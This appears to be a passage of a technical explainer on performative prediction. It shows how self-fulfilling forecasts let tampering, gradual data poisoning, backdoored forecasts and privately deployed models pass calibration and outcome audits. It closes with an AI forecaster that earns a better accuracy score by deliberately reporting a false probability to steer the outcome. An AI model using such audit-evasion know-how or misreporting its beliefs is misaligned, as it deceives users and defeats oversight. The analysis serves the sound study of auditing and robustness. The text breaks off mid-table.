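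With many parameters, the search can become intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once feedback is even slightly too strong for simple retraining to converge, finding a model that retraining would leave unchanged can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even for linear responses and squared error. Any method that works by refitting the model may need exponentially many refits.

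Perdomo's results are more encouraging because he sets an easier goal. He allows randomised forecasts, assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction about that person, and requires only that the errors average out across a chosen set of checks. Existing algorithms can achieve this without knowing the response function, even if it has jumps. One of them gives the most weight to past errors on similar cases and forecasts, then picks a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. The average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases about halve it. This limit on the average error holds even if the response changes from one round to the next. However, no such guarantee covers a single forecast about a single bank.

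A manipulator needs much less knowledge. In the bank example, the trader only has to know that depositors will panic, because any forecast from 0.85 to 1 is off by at most five percentage points, which is too little to notice without a large number of banks.

Changes in how depositors respond can also work against the trader. Suppose a government guarantee makes depositors calmer, and the 0.9 in the formula falls to 0.5. The slope then never exceeds 0.75, and the only fixed point is at about 0.05. A forecast of 0.94 would still do great harm, because runs would follow in about 55 per cent of cases. But it would be about 40 percentage points too high, and anyone who compared such forecasts with the outcomes could see that something was wrong.

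## Does checking against outcomes still expose tampering?

An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes wants to reach one of two conclusions. Either the forecasts missed by more than chance allows, which suggests tampering, or they matched the outcomes, which suggests that nobody interfered. The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Tampering changes the forecast.
2. The outcome does not depend on the forecast.
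3. Enough outcomes become known, and soon enough to matter.
4. An honest forecaster would have passed the same check.

All four hold well enough for a rain forecast. Statisticians who study how to score forecasters usually assume, without saying so, that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy as a rare one that states the assumption openly, specifying that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

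### Tampering that moves the outcome

Suppose the untampered forecast is the fixed point, a/(1 − b), so that it comes true on average, and someone adds d to it. The average outcome then moves by b·d. This outcome shift is the real effect of the tampering. Since the forecast moved by d, the auditor observes an error of size (1 − b)·d. When b is between 0 and 1, the outcome shift and the size of the error add up to d, so for a given d, the more the tampering changes the outcome, the smaller the error the auditor sees.

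In a hypothetical case with a = 20 and b = 0.8, the fixed point is 100. If someone adds 10 to the forecast, the published forecast is 110 and the average outcome is 108. The tampering has moved the average outcome by 8 and left an average error of 2.

Single outcomes also vary for other reasons. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 10. The auditor averages the errors and asks whether the result is too far from zero to be chance. A common standard is 5 per cent significance with 80 per cent power: the auditor wrongly accuses one clean forecaster in twenty, and catches tampering of the given size four times in five. The number of outcomes the auditor needs is then roughly

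n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ size of the average error)²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the power. For an error of 2 this gives (28 ÷ 2)² = 196 outcomes. Without feedback the same tampering leaves an error of 10, and 8 outcomes are enough. The table uses, for each b, the value of a that puts the fixed point at 100.

| Feedback strength b | Average outcome after a forecast of 110 | Observed error | Outcome shift | Outcomes needed |
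|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 109.5 | −0.5 | +9.5 | 3,136 |
| 0.8 | 108 | −2 | +8 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 105 | −5 | +5 | 32 |
| 0 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 95 | −15 | −5 | 4 |

If the outcomes arrive monthly, collecting 196 of them takes more than sixteen years, and every month the outcome is 8 higher than it would have been. An operator who tracked the average squared error instead would see it rise from 100 to 104.

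To move the outcome by 8 when b is 0.8, an attacker has to add 10 to the forecast, which leaves an error of only 2. When b is 0.2, the attacker has to add 40, which leaves an error of 32 that would stand out in the first outcome. Outcome checks are therefore weakest where the forecast influences events most. If the response is curved and has several fixed points, as in the bank run, the error can even be zero.

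Self-negating feedback helps the auditor by enlarging the error that tampering causes, but it enlarges honest errors by the same factor. With b = −0.5, an honest forecast that is accidentally 10 too high misses by 15, as does a forecast that was tampered with to be 10 too high.

These sample sizes are somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that the auditor already knows how noisy the outcomes are, and four outcomes are too few to learn this from. It also assumes that the noise in each outcome is independent, but a recession, for example, can push a whole year of outcomes in the same direction.

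The formula also assumes that the attacker tampers with every forecast, but a backdoor tampers with only some. Suppose that, with b = 0.8, the attacker adds 10 to one forecast in ten. The average error over all forecasts falls to 0.2, and an auditor who pools them needs about 19,600 outcomes. If the auditor somehow knew which forecasts had been changed, 196 of those would still be enough, and collecting them would take about 1,960 forecasts in all. Tampering can therefore change individual forecasts without changing the average that the auditor checks.

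### Outcomes that come late or never

Some outcomes come too late to expose tampering before people act on the forecast. A forecast of whether a bridge will last another thirty years can influence this year's budget, but no one can score it before the money is spent.

In other cases, the forecast itself prevents the outcome from being observed. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25 per cent. If someone raises an applicant's prediction from 8 to 30 per cent, the applicant gets no loan, so there is no repayment record to compare with the prediction. The lender has repayment records only for people with predictions of 25 per cent or less, and the model may look excellent for them.

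Separate forecasts for each possible policy have the same gap. Outcomes can confirm that these forecasts are right about the conditions that actually occur (what Boeken and colleagues call observational correctness), but not that they are right about the conditions that do not occur (counterfactual correctness).

A manipulator can avoid detection by falsifying the forecast for a policy that will then not be followed. Suppose hospitals face a 30 per cent weekly risk of overload without restrictions and a 20 per cent risk with them, and the health ministry imposes restrictions whenever the forecast without them reaches 50 per cent. Someone who wants restrictions changes the 30 to 80 and leaves the 20 alone. The ministry imposes restrictions, hospitals overload in about 20 per cent of weeks, and the published 20 per cent passes every check. Nobody observes a week without restrictions, so the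 false 80 per cent can't be checked against outcomes.

Experiments could show how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, but they need enough cases too. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, found settings with too few trials available to detect any feedback.

### When the honest figure fails and the false one passes

Suppose a city's health office expects a heat wave to put 100 people in hospital if nobody takes precautions. The higher its forecast, the more people stay indoors and check on elderly neighbours, so a forecast of f leads to m(f) = 100 − 0.5·f admissions. The office publishes its honest projection of 100, and 50 people are admitted.

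Suppose the tourist board persuades someone to lower the figure to 67. Fewer people take precautions, and about 67 people are admitted to hospital. The lowered figure is almost exactly right, while the honest one was out by 50. An auditor who only compared each figure with the number of admissions would clear the tampered figure and suspect the honest one, although the tampering put about 17 more people in hospital.

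The linear case explains the reversal. The observed error is (1 − b) times the distance from the published forecast to the fixed point, regardless of who chose that forecast or why. The size of the manipulation is the distance from the published forecast to the untampered one, f₀. An outcome check can therefore measure manipulation only if f₀ is at or near the fixed point. An honest projection may be far from the fixed point, and so may an honest forecast from a system that has misjudged how people will react.

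If the office labels its 100 in advance as a projection of admissions without precautions, the 50 actual admissions neither refute nor confirm it, since the true figure without precautions might have been 80 or 120. Routine outcome checks also put pressure on the office, because staff who expect to lose their jobs over a miss of 50 have a reason to publish 67 even if the tourist board plays no part.

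### Medical models that look better as they do harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by its discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate patients who will have an outcome from those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

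Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. Their deliberately simple setting has two groups of patients, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the hospital had the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off, which means only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

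Under these assumptions, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment does not make the outcome less likely in either group. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. The paper calls a model "self-fulfilling" whenever its AUC does not fall, which is not the same as b being above zero. Harm is a separate matter, and the model harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or introduces one that hurts them.

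Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. A model trained on the centre's records predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the people who were benefiting from it.

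An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the AUC. A centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model learned to give the slow-growing group a score of 60 per cent and the fast-growing group 50 per cent. The centre now treats only patients who score above 55 per cent, so only those with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy.

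When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths among patients who had the lower one. Before deployment, these were 60 out of 110 and 50 out of 90, so the AUC was 0.55. After deployment, they were 60 out of 90 and 70 out of 110, so the AUC was 0.65. The model improved on its usual measure even though 20 more patients died.

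Such cases do not depend on extreme assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for many combinations of moderate treatment effects, keeping only those in which the treatment helped patients on average. In some harmful cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Whether the theorem applies does not depend on how well the model performed on the old records, so good results in earlier tests do not rule out harm.

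Checking against outcomes can also make a useful model look faulty. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of heart attack in one group of 100 patients and a 30 per cent risk in another group of 100. Doctors previously gave neither group preventive treatment, but they now use the model to treat the high-risk group and halve its risk to 15 per cent. This prevents fifteen heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, the high-risk group's risk would return to 30 per cent.

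In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 per cent now survive. A calibration check would reveal this gap, which the AUC did not show. However, the successful heart-attack model also has a gap, since it predicts a 30 per cent risk for a group in which 15 per cent have heart attacks.

The paper's other main theorem explains why. A model that was calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment did not change or had no effect. Any model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, must therefore fail a calibration check on the old records or the new ones. Such a failure is not proof of tampering, and an auditor who required models to pass both checks would approve only those that did not change outcomes.

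The theorem suggests that an auditor should compare new outcomes with records from before the suspected tampering. Suppose the radiotherapy centre's cut-off is 40 per cent. The honest scores of 60 and 50 per cent are both above it, so everyone still gets treatment. Then someone lowers the score for fast-growing tumours from 50 to 30 per cent. The centre stops treating those patients, and 30 per cent of them survive. The tampering has lowered both the forecast and the survival rate by 20 percentage points, so the new records match the false score exactly. An auditor who has kept the old records can find the discrepancy, because they show that half of those patients used to survive, provided that nothing else about the patients or their care has changed in the meantime.

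In real hospitals, doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before a model was introduced, they sometimes overrule its scores, and patients do not fall into two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to later work. They are concerned that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to focus on predictive performance, which in their setting can improve as patients do worse.

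### How much a passed calibration test proves

The false radiotherapy score came true because the numbers happened to fit. A forecaster can also pass a check against outcomes deliberately, by using the randomised forecasts that Perdomo studied. This works however the forecasts affect the outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits.

These tests are more demanding than ordinary calibration. For each check, the auditor gives every case a weight, which can depend on the published forecast and on what was known about the person beforehand. The auditor multiplies each weight by the observed error and averages the results. Setting every weight to 1 only checks that forecasts and outcomes agree overall. Setting the weight to 1 for women over sixty with forecasts near 30 per cent, and to 0 for everyone else, checks calibration within that group. The forecaster passes if every average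 is close to zero.

With a hundred such checks, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every weighted average will be within 0.05 of zero only after about 177,000 cases. This is a worst-case figure, and an actual forecaster might need far fewer.

Such a system may have helped cause the outcomes that match its forecasts, but an observer who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might mistake it for an excellent predictor with no influence on events. Its forecasts don't even have to be informative, as Perdomo's example of a forecaster who stays around 50 per cent shows. The system passes the check because its forecasts fit the outcomes they helped to create, and a manipulator's forecasts can pass for the same reason.

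A forecaster doesn't even need to know the subject to pass. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) starts from a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. They showed that someone who knows nothing about how the data arise can be almost certain to pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, by using a random device to help choose forecasts. Later work extended this to every test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. If the forecaster knows the rules of such a test, an auditor can predict the result before any data arrive.

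Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, stating what it would predict after every possible sequence of events. Any ignorant forecaster will fail on some sequences, however it randomises. But this protection is weak, because if the auditor has a limited list of ways in which the data might arise, an ignorant forecaster can still choose its theory so that it will very probably pass under all of them. The test also takes the sequence of events as given, so it does not address forecasts that change what happens.

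A forecaster who knows the subject can use that knowledge to mislead. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who profits from what the audience does and must keep passing a calibration test. In their main example, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 per cent, and the two are equally common. Vaguer forecasts keep users on the site longer because the users look for more information, while sharper ones improve the platform's reputation. For some combinations of these two motives, the most profitable forecasts are 15 and 85 per cent.

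To stay calibrated, the platform has to give the same forecast on days with different true chances. When the true chance is 5 per cent, it publishes 15 per cent eight times out of nine and 85 per cent the ninth time. It does the reverse when the true chance is 95 per cent. The days with a forecast of 15 per cent then have good markets 15 per cent of the time, since (8 × 5 + 95) ÷ 9 = 15. Calibration tests will not reject these forecasts, even though the platform tells its users almost the opposite of what it knows on one day in nine.

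The market in this example does not respond to the forecast, so calibration is a weak test for tampering even without feedback. Calibration still limits the platform, which can blur its forecasts but cannot exaggerate them. If it regularly published 0 or 100 per cent, the outcomes would eventually prove it wrong.

Too few outcomes create the opposite risk, that a test will reject an honest forecaster, as Jain and Perchet also point out. After a single day, an honest forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain is at least 20 points away from what happened, so a strict test would reject it whether or not it rained. A tester has to start with a wide margin and tighten it slowly, which gives a manipulator more room to distort early forecasts.

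Blurring worsens the platform's average Brier score to 0.1275, from the 0.0475 it would get by reporting truthfully. But 0.1275 looks respectable by itself, since a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would get 0.25. An auditor would have to know how well an honest forecaster with the same information could have done to recognise the score as a sign of tampering.

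## Retraining on outcomes the model helped to cause

Most operators retrain their models regularly. A lender refits its loan-default model to the latest repayments, and a navigation service refits its travel-time model to recent journeys. If the old forecasts changed those outcomes, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one. A manipulated forecast can then influence later models even if the attacker never returns. Whether retraining removes or preserves the distortion depends mainly on the feedback strength.

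### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes that people produce once that model is in use. In repeated retraining, the operator deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), fits a new model that minimizes the average loss on those data, and deploys it. The loss is the penalty for a prediction error, such as the squared error.

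A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is scored on the data its own use produces. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a loan model, adapted from a coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues.

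Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. Its model has one parameter, s, and predicts that 50 + s per cent of the first group and 50 − s per cent of the second will repay. The actual repayment rates are 60 + 0.3·s and 40 − 0.3·s per cent, because applicants respond to how the lender scores them. If the lender starts at s = 0 and keeps retraining, s rises to 10, then 13, then 13.9, and settles at 14.3. The model then predicts repayment rates of 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, which match the actual rates.

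The optimal model has s = 25. It predicts repayment rates of 75 and 25 per cent, but the actual rates are 67.5 and 32.5 per cent, so it misses by 7.5 points in each group. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because it pushes the two groups' repayment rates further apart, and individual outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are far from 50 per cent. Retraining never reaches this model because each round takes the current data as given.

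The two kinds of model are the same in the simpler case where a forecast changes the average outcome but not the scatter around it. Under squared error, both are then the fixed point.

### When retraining settles down

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if three numbers are in the right proportion.

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
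- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As the parameters vary, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It therefore has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.

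If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. For a forecast of a single number, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 1. If the response is linear, ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that result from retraining each on its own data. On the data from θ′, the average loss is lowest at G(θ′), so its slope there is zero (the full proof also covers a lowest point at the edge of the allowed range). Now replace those data with the data from θ. The data change by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the slope at the same point is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Since the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the lowest point, the new lowest point, G(θ), cannot be further away than this slope divided by γ:

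‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining from any starting model then converges to the same model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. If εβ/γ is 0.8, the distance to that model falls below 1 per cent of its initial size within 21 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one condition is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameter, retraining can alternate forever between the two ends of the allowed range, however weak the feedback is. With limited data, retraining only gets close to the stable model, and the amount of data the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of variables.

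A second theorem in the paper shows that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the loan example, if s cannot exceed 50, this bound is 30 points, while the actual distance is 10.7.

### One distortion, or one every round

In the earlier example, a = 20, b = 0.8 and the fixed point is 100. If each new model publishes the average outcome of the previous round, adding 10 to the forecast once raises the average outcome to 108. The next model then publishes 108, and the average outcome is 106.4. After t rounds of retraining, a one-time distortion d has shrunk to d·bᵗ. Here it halves about every three rounds and falls below 1 after eleven. The excess in the outcomes, 8 in the first round and 6.4 in the next, eventually adds up to 40, five times the first round's effect.

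An attacker who can alter the training data in every round can prevent this recovery. If each new model learns from outcomes that are too high by p, its forecast is a + b·f + p, where f is the previous forecast. The forecasts settle at (a + p)/(1 − b), which is p/(1 − b) above the clean fixed point. With b = 0.8, adding 1 unit per round eventually raises the forecast by 5 units. The table gives the final forecast for p = 1.

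| Feedback strength b | Shift in forecast | Outcome shift | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +20 | +19 | −1 |
| 0.8 | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −1 |

The observed error is always the same size as p, so an auditor cannot use it to measure how far the forecasts have moved. With noise of standard deviation 10, the auditor would need about 784 outcomes to detect an error of 1.

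Without retraining, an attacker would have to add 5 to every forecast to get the result in the second row. Retraining makes the cause harder to find, because each batch of training data contains an alteration of only 1. The effect is no harder to find in the outcomes, because the observed error is the same in both cases.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the true outcomes. If the attacker has altered the outcome records and the auditor uses the same records, the auditor will measure no error. With b = 0.8, the true outcomes average 104, but the recorded outcomes average 105 and the model forecasts 105.

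Training can also become biased without an attacker. *Clipped SGD Algorithms for Performative Prediction* (Li, Yemini and Wai, 2024) studies clipping, which limits how far each training step can move the parameters and is often used to protect privacy. Clipping can leave a lasting bias, and feedback enlarges it. In the notation above, the paper proves that the worst-case distance from the stable model grows in proportion to 1/(γ − βε), which becomes 1/(1 − b) for a single forecast with positive feedback. It also finds that a training method that tracks what clipping removes and later restores it can avoid the bias.

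The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning of continually updated models as a possible direction for future attacks. Based on the arithmetic, such attacks would probably work best on strongly self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Negative feedback and second fixed points

When b is negative, a single distortion changes sign with each round of retraining. If b = −0.5, a distortion of +10 becomes −5 after one round and +2.5 after two. Self-negating feedback also weakens persistent poisoning. With the same b, a bias of 1 added every round produces shifts of 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.63, approaching 0.67.

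If b is below −1, the swings grow instead. With b = −1.2, a distortion of 10 becomes −12, then 14.4, and so on until the forecasts reach some limit on the possible outcomes. An operator would notice the swings, but an accidental error of 10 would have caused the same ones.

When there are several fixed points, a single act of tampering can have permanent effects. In the bank-run example, an attacker only has to push the forecast from 6 to 55 per cent once. The operator's clean retraining then raises it to about 94 per cent, the level it reaches from any starting forecast above 50 per cent.

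An attacker can also push the forecast up gradually. Suppose the newspaper retrains every month and the attacker adds five percentage points to the recorded share of bank runs each time. The forecast rises from 6 to about 17 per cent and stays there. If the attacker adds seven points instead, no low fixed point remains, so the forecast climbs slowly, passes 50 per cent at the twentieth retraining and reaches 100 per cent five months later. The average observed error never exceeds six percentage points. The attacker can stop once the forecast has passed 50 per cent.

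The 2020 theorem doesn't apply to this example, because the slope of the response exceeds 1 in the middle. An operator who checks only that the feedback is weak near today's forecast can't rule out such a jump.

### Stable models that perform badly

Retraining can converge to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed such a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a simple version, the model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is 0.8·θ, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the outcome. Retraining cuts θ by a fifth each round, so it approaches 0. But when the model's effect on the outcome is included, the loss is −0.3·θ², which is highest at 0, so each round of retraining increases the loss.

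That loss equals half the squared error minus half the squared outcome, so it favours large outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. Retraining improves the fit but does not account for the model's influence on the outcome. The model at 0 would be perfect if only squared error mattered, so a stable model can forecast accurately and still serve its operator badly.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own views confirmed. In their example, the problem arises when the sensitivity exceeds γ/(2β), half the level at which retraining stops converging. Above γ/(2β), the 2020 limit on the distance between stable and optimal models is too loose to rule anything out. Below it, and under a further condition on how the data respond to mixtures of models, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so an operator can search for the optimal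 model directly. That search requires data on how people respond to different models, which retraining alone does not provide.

### Mixtures of models

The 2020 theorem also does not apply when feedback is strong. A single stable model may then not exist or may be intractable to find. An operator could try to restore the theorem's conditions by adding a penalty for large parameters, which raises γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to do this may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

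*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that an operator can reach a stable mixture however people respond, even if a small change in the model causes a large change in their response.

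Their method uses no-regret learning. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight on the same data. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model.

Suppose an operator runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then draws one of the T models at random for each use. Because the average regret is small, those models did almost as well on the recorded data as any single model would have. The recorded data differ only by chance from what the models would produce on average, and chance errors cancel out over many rounds. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, with a gap equal to the average regret. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on the full history is a no-regret algorithm, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

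Unlike in ordinary retraining, each new forecast can change the risk it is meant to predict. In the health ministry example, the risk is 0.8 without restrictions and 0.2 with them, and the ministry imposes them when the forecast is at least 0.5. A model retrained only on the latest week therefore alternates between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. If the operator instead starts at 0.5 and retrains on all past weeks, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.44 and so on, getting closer to 0.5. The ministry then imposes restrictions every other week. No constant forecast would have done better than 0.5 over those weeks, but each forecast near 0.5 still misses that week's risk by about 0.3.

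Retraining on the full history also makes a distortion fade more slowly. In the example with b = 0.8, suppose the first model publishes 110 instead of 100. After ten rounds of retraining on only the latest outcomes, about 1 of the 10 extra units remains. If each model is trained on all outcomes so far, 5.4 units remain. A long clean record from before the tampering would help by diluting the distorted outcomes.

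Farina and Perdomo's result also holds when several forecasters influence the same outcomes, as competing navigation apps do, and when people respond to all past models, not just the current one. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows how to reach a stable mixture with exponentially fewer deployments, which matters because people act on every model the operator tries out.

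The result does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take in a series of situations. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives an example in which, for every mixture, some policy would do substantially better. The problem arises when the system's behaviour changes how one situation leads to the next. Without further assumptions, mixtures can guarantee only a weaker, local kind of stability.

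### Learning from partly corrupted data

None of these methods is designed to separate false data from true. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies retraining when an attacker can replace a limited share of the records with anything.

Training relies on estimated averages, and one extreme record can ruin an ordinary average. For estimates that depend on rewards, where a false value can be arbitrarily large, their method discards the records furthest from the median and averages the rest. The share it discards matches the share assumed to be corrupted. They proved that retraining then ends near a stable policy. Apart from terms that don't depend on corruption, the distance from that policy grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so cutting the share to a quarter would halve that part of the error.

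The proof requires the feedback to be weak relative to the penalty that keeps policies from changing too sharply. It also requires that less than half of every batch be corrupted and that the system keep trying every action in every situation.

Pollatos and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world of 64 squares, in which the rewards depended on the policy in use. They corrupted 1 per cent of the records and varied the size of the false rewards. With ordinary averages, the policies kept swinging from round to round, and larger false rewards caused larger swings. The robust method was almost unaffected. Both methods did worse as the corrupted share rose.

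This defence works when an attacker changes a few records by large amounts. An attacker who adds 1 unit to every record has corrupted all of them, so the guarantee does not apply. With noise of standard deviation 10, the shifted records would not stand out, and removing the extreme ones would still leave the average about 1 too high. When b is 0.8, that error would move the forecast by 5.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) offers another way to protect against small shifts, which is to train each model for the worst data within a set distance of the observed data. Under conditions similar to those of the 2020 theorem, retraining converges to a stable model, or to a limited region around one if the calculations are approximate. The operator still has to decide in advance how large a shift to guard against.

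### Prediction intervals under feedback

Some forecasters publish a range with each forecast and state how often the outcome should fall inside it. Conformal prediction is a common way to set these ranges. For a 90 per cent range, the forecaster picks a margin that would have covered about 90 per cent of past errors. This works for almost any model, provided that new cases come from the same process as the old ones. That condition fails when forecasts affect outcomes, because a new model changes the process that produces them.

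*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines when ranges can be valid for the data that a stable model produces. Its measure of sensitivity, L, is based on the largest change in the probability of any event. For a yes-or-no outcome with a straight-line response, L equals the size of b.

If L is below 1, valid ranges are possible but require roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. This follows from the same arithmetic that makes persistent poisoning effective. Suppose two populations respond identically to every forecast, except that the outcome is always higher by δ in one of them. Their stable forecasts differ by δ/(1 − L). To locate the stable forecast with a given precision, a forecaster must therefore measure the response 1/(1 − L) times as precisely, and the data required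 grows with the square of the precision.

If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both the stated coverage and ranges narrow enough to exclude anything, however much data it uses. The proof compares two populations, one where the chance of the event is always slightly above the forecast and one where it is always slightly below. They produce nearly identical data, but the first has a stable forecast close to 1 and the second has one close to 0. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that an operator in this position should weaken the forecast's influence on decisions instead of collecting more data.

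The researchers also simulated borrowers who adjust their finances in response to a credit model, starting from a real dataset. When borrowers adjusted strongly, prediction ranges based on old data covered far fewer than the intended 90 per cent of outcomes. When the researchers retrained the model until it settled and then set the ranges from fresh data, coverage stayed close to 90 per cent, though the ranges were wider. The coverage guarantee holds on average across the population, so coverage could still be poor for particular groups.

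### Stability and tampering

A model is stable if it agrees with the data that its use produces, regardless of what an untampered system would have published. In the example with altered records, the model forecasts 105 and the records average 105, so retraining changes nothing. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee would hold there too, because their theorem allows the data to depend on the models in any way, including through an attacker who edits the records. Prediction ranges fitted to the altered records would also cover the right share of altered outcomes.

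An institution can also show people a different model from the one it uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues proved that doing so can give the institution a lower loss than any model it could use openly. In the loan example, suppose the lender tells applicants that it expects 100 per cent of the first group and none of the second to repay, and their actual repayment rates become 75 and 25 per cent. The lender privately uses a model that predicts exactly those rates. Its average squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.225 for the best model the lender could use openly. An auditor who checked only the private model against repayments would find it perfectly calibrated. The researchers also considered institutions that count deception as harmful to themselves, for instance because users might leave, and found that this was not enough to protect users.

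An operator with an independent record of the true outcomes can test for persistent poisoning by retraining on that record. In the example with b = 0.8, the forecast would drift from 105 to 104, then to 103.2, and eventually back to 100, which would reveal the poisoning. But in the bank-run example, if tampering had already moved the forecast to 94 per cent, retraining on clean records would leave it there.

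## Forecasters rewarded for steering the outcome

An AI forecaster can distort its forecasts without an outside attacker. If its reward depends on accuracy and its forecasts affect outcomes, it can earn more by making those outcomes easier to predict, even if it has to report a number that differs from its actual estimate.

### How an accuracy reward goes wrong

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best on average by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse, as with the Brier score. For an event with probability q and a forecast of p, the expected squared error is

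(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting a probability p that differs from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 0.5. A forecaster that can't change q can only reduce the first term, so it reports p = q.

When the forecast is performative, q becomes m(p), so the forecaster can also reduce its expected error by making the event more predictable. Suppose m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. At the only fixed point, 0.4, there is no miss and the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the event has probability 0.2. The miss adds 0.04 to the expected error, but the unpredictability falls to 0.16. The total is 0.20, so the forecaster gets a better score by deliberately reporting the wrong probability.

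The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so for any forecast the expected value is

m(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − m(p))p² = m(p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The error therefore keeps falling as the forecast falls, so a forecast of 0 gives the lowest error. The table varies the feedback strength while keeping the fixed point at 0.4, where the error is always 0.24.

| Feedback strength b | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
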